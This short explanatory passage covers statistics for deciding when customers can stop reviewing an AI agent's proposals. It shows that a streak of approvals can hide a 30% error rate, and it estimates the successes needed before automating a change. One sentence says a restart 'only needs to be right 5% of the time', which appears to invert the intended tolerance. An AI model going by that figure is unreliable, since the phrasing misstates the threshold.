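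Suppose an agent is wrong 30% of the time, and its approvers reject 13.6% of the wrong proposals and none of the right ones. There is then about a 61% chance (0.959¹²) that they approve 12 proposals in a row. If they did, the customer would see a perfect record and stop reviewing the agent's proposals, even though 30% of them are wrong.

The customer should count how many changes worked and check whether the problem came back. Even if 12 out of 12 succeed, the failure rate could still be 22%. That is good enough for the restart, which only needs to be right 5% of the time, so the customer could reasonably automate it. A change that needs to be right 95% of the time would require about 59 successes in a row, which could take much longer than four weeks.
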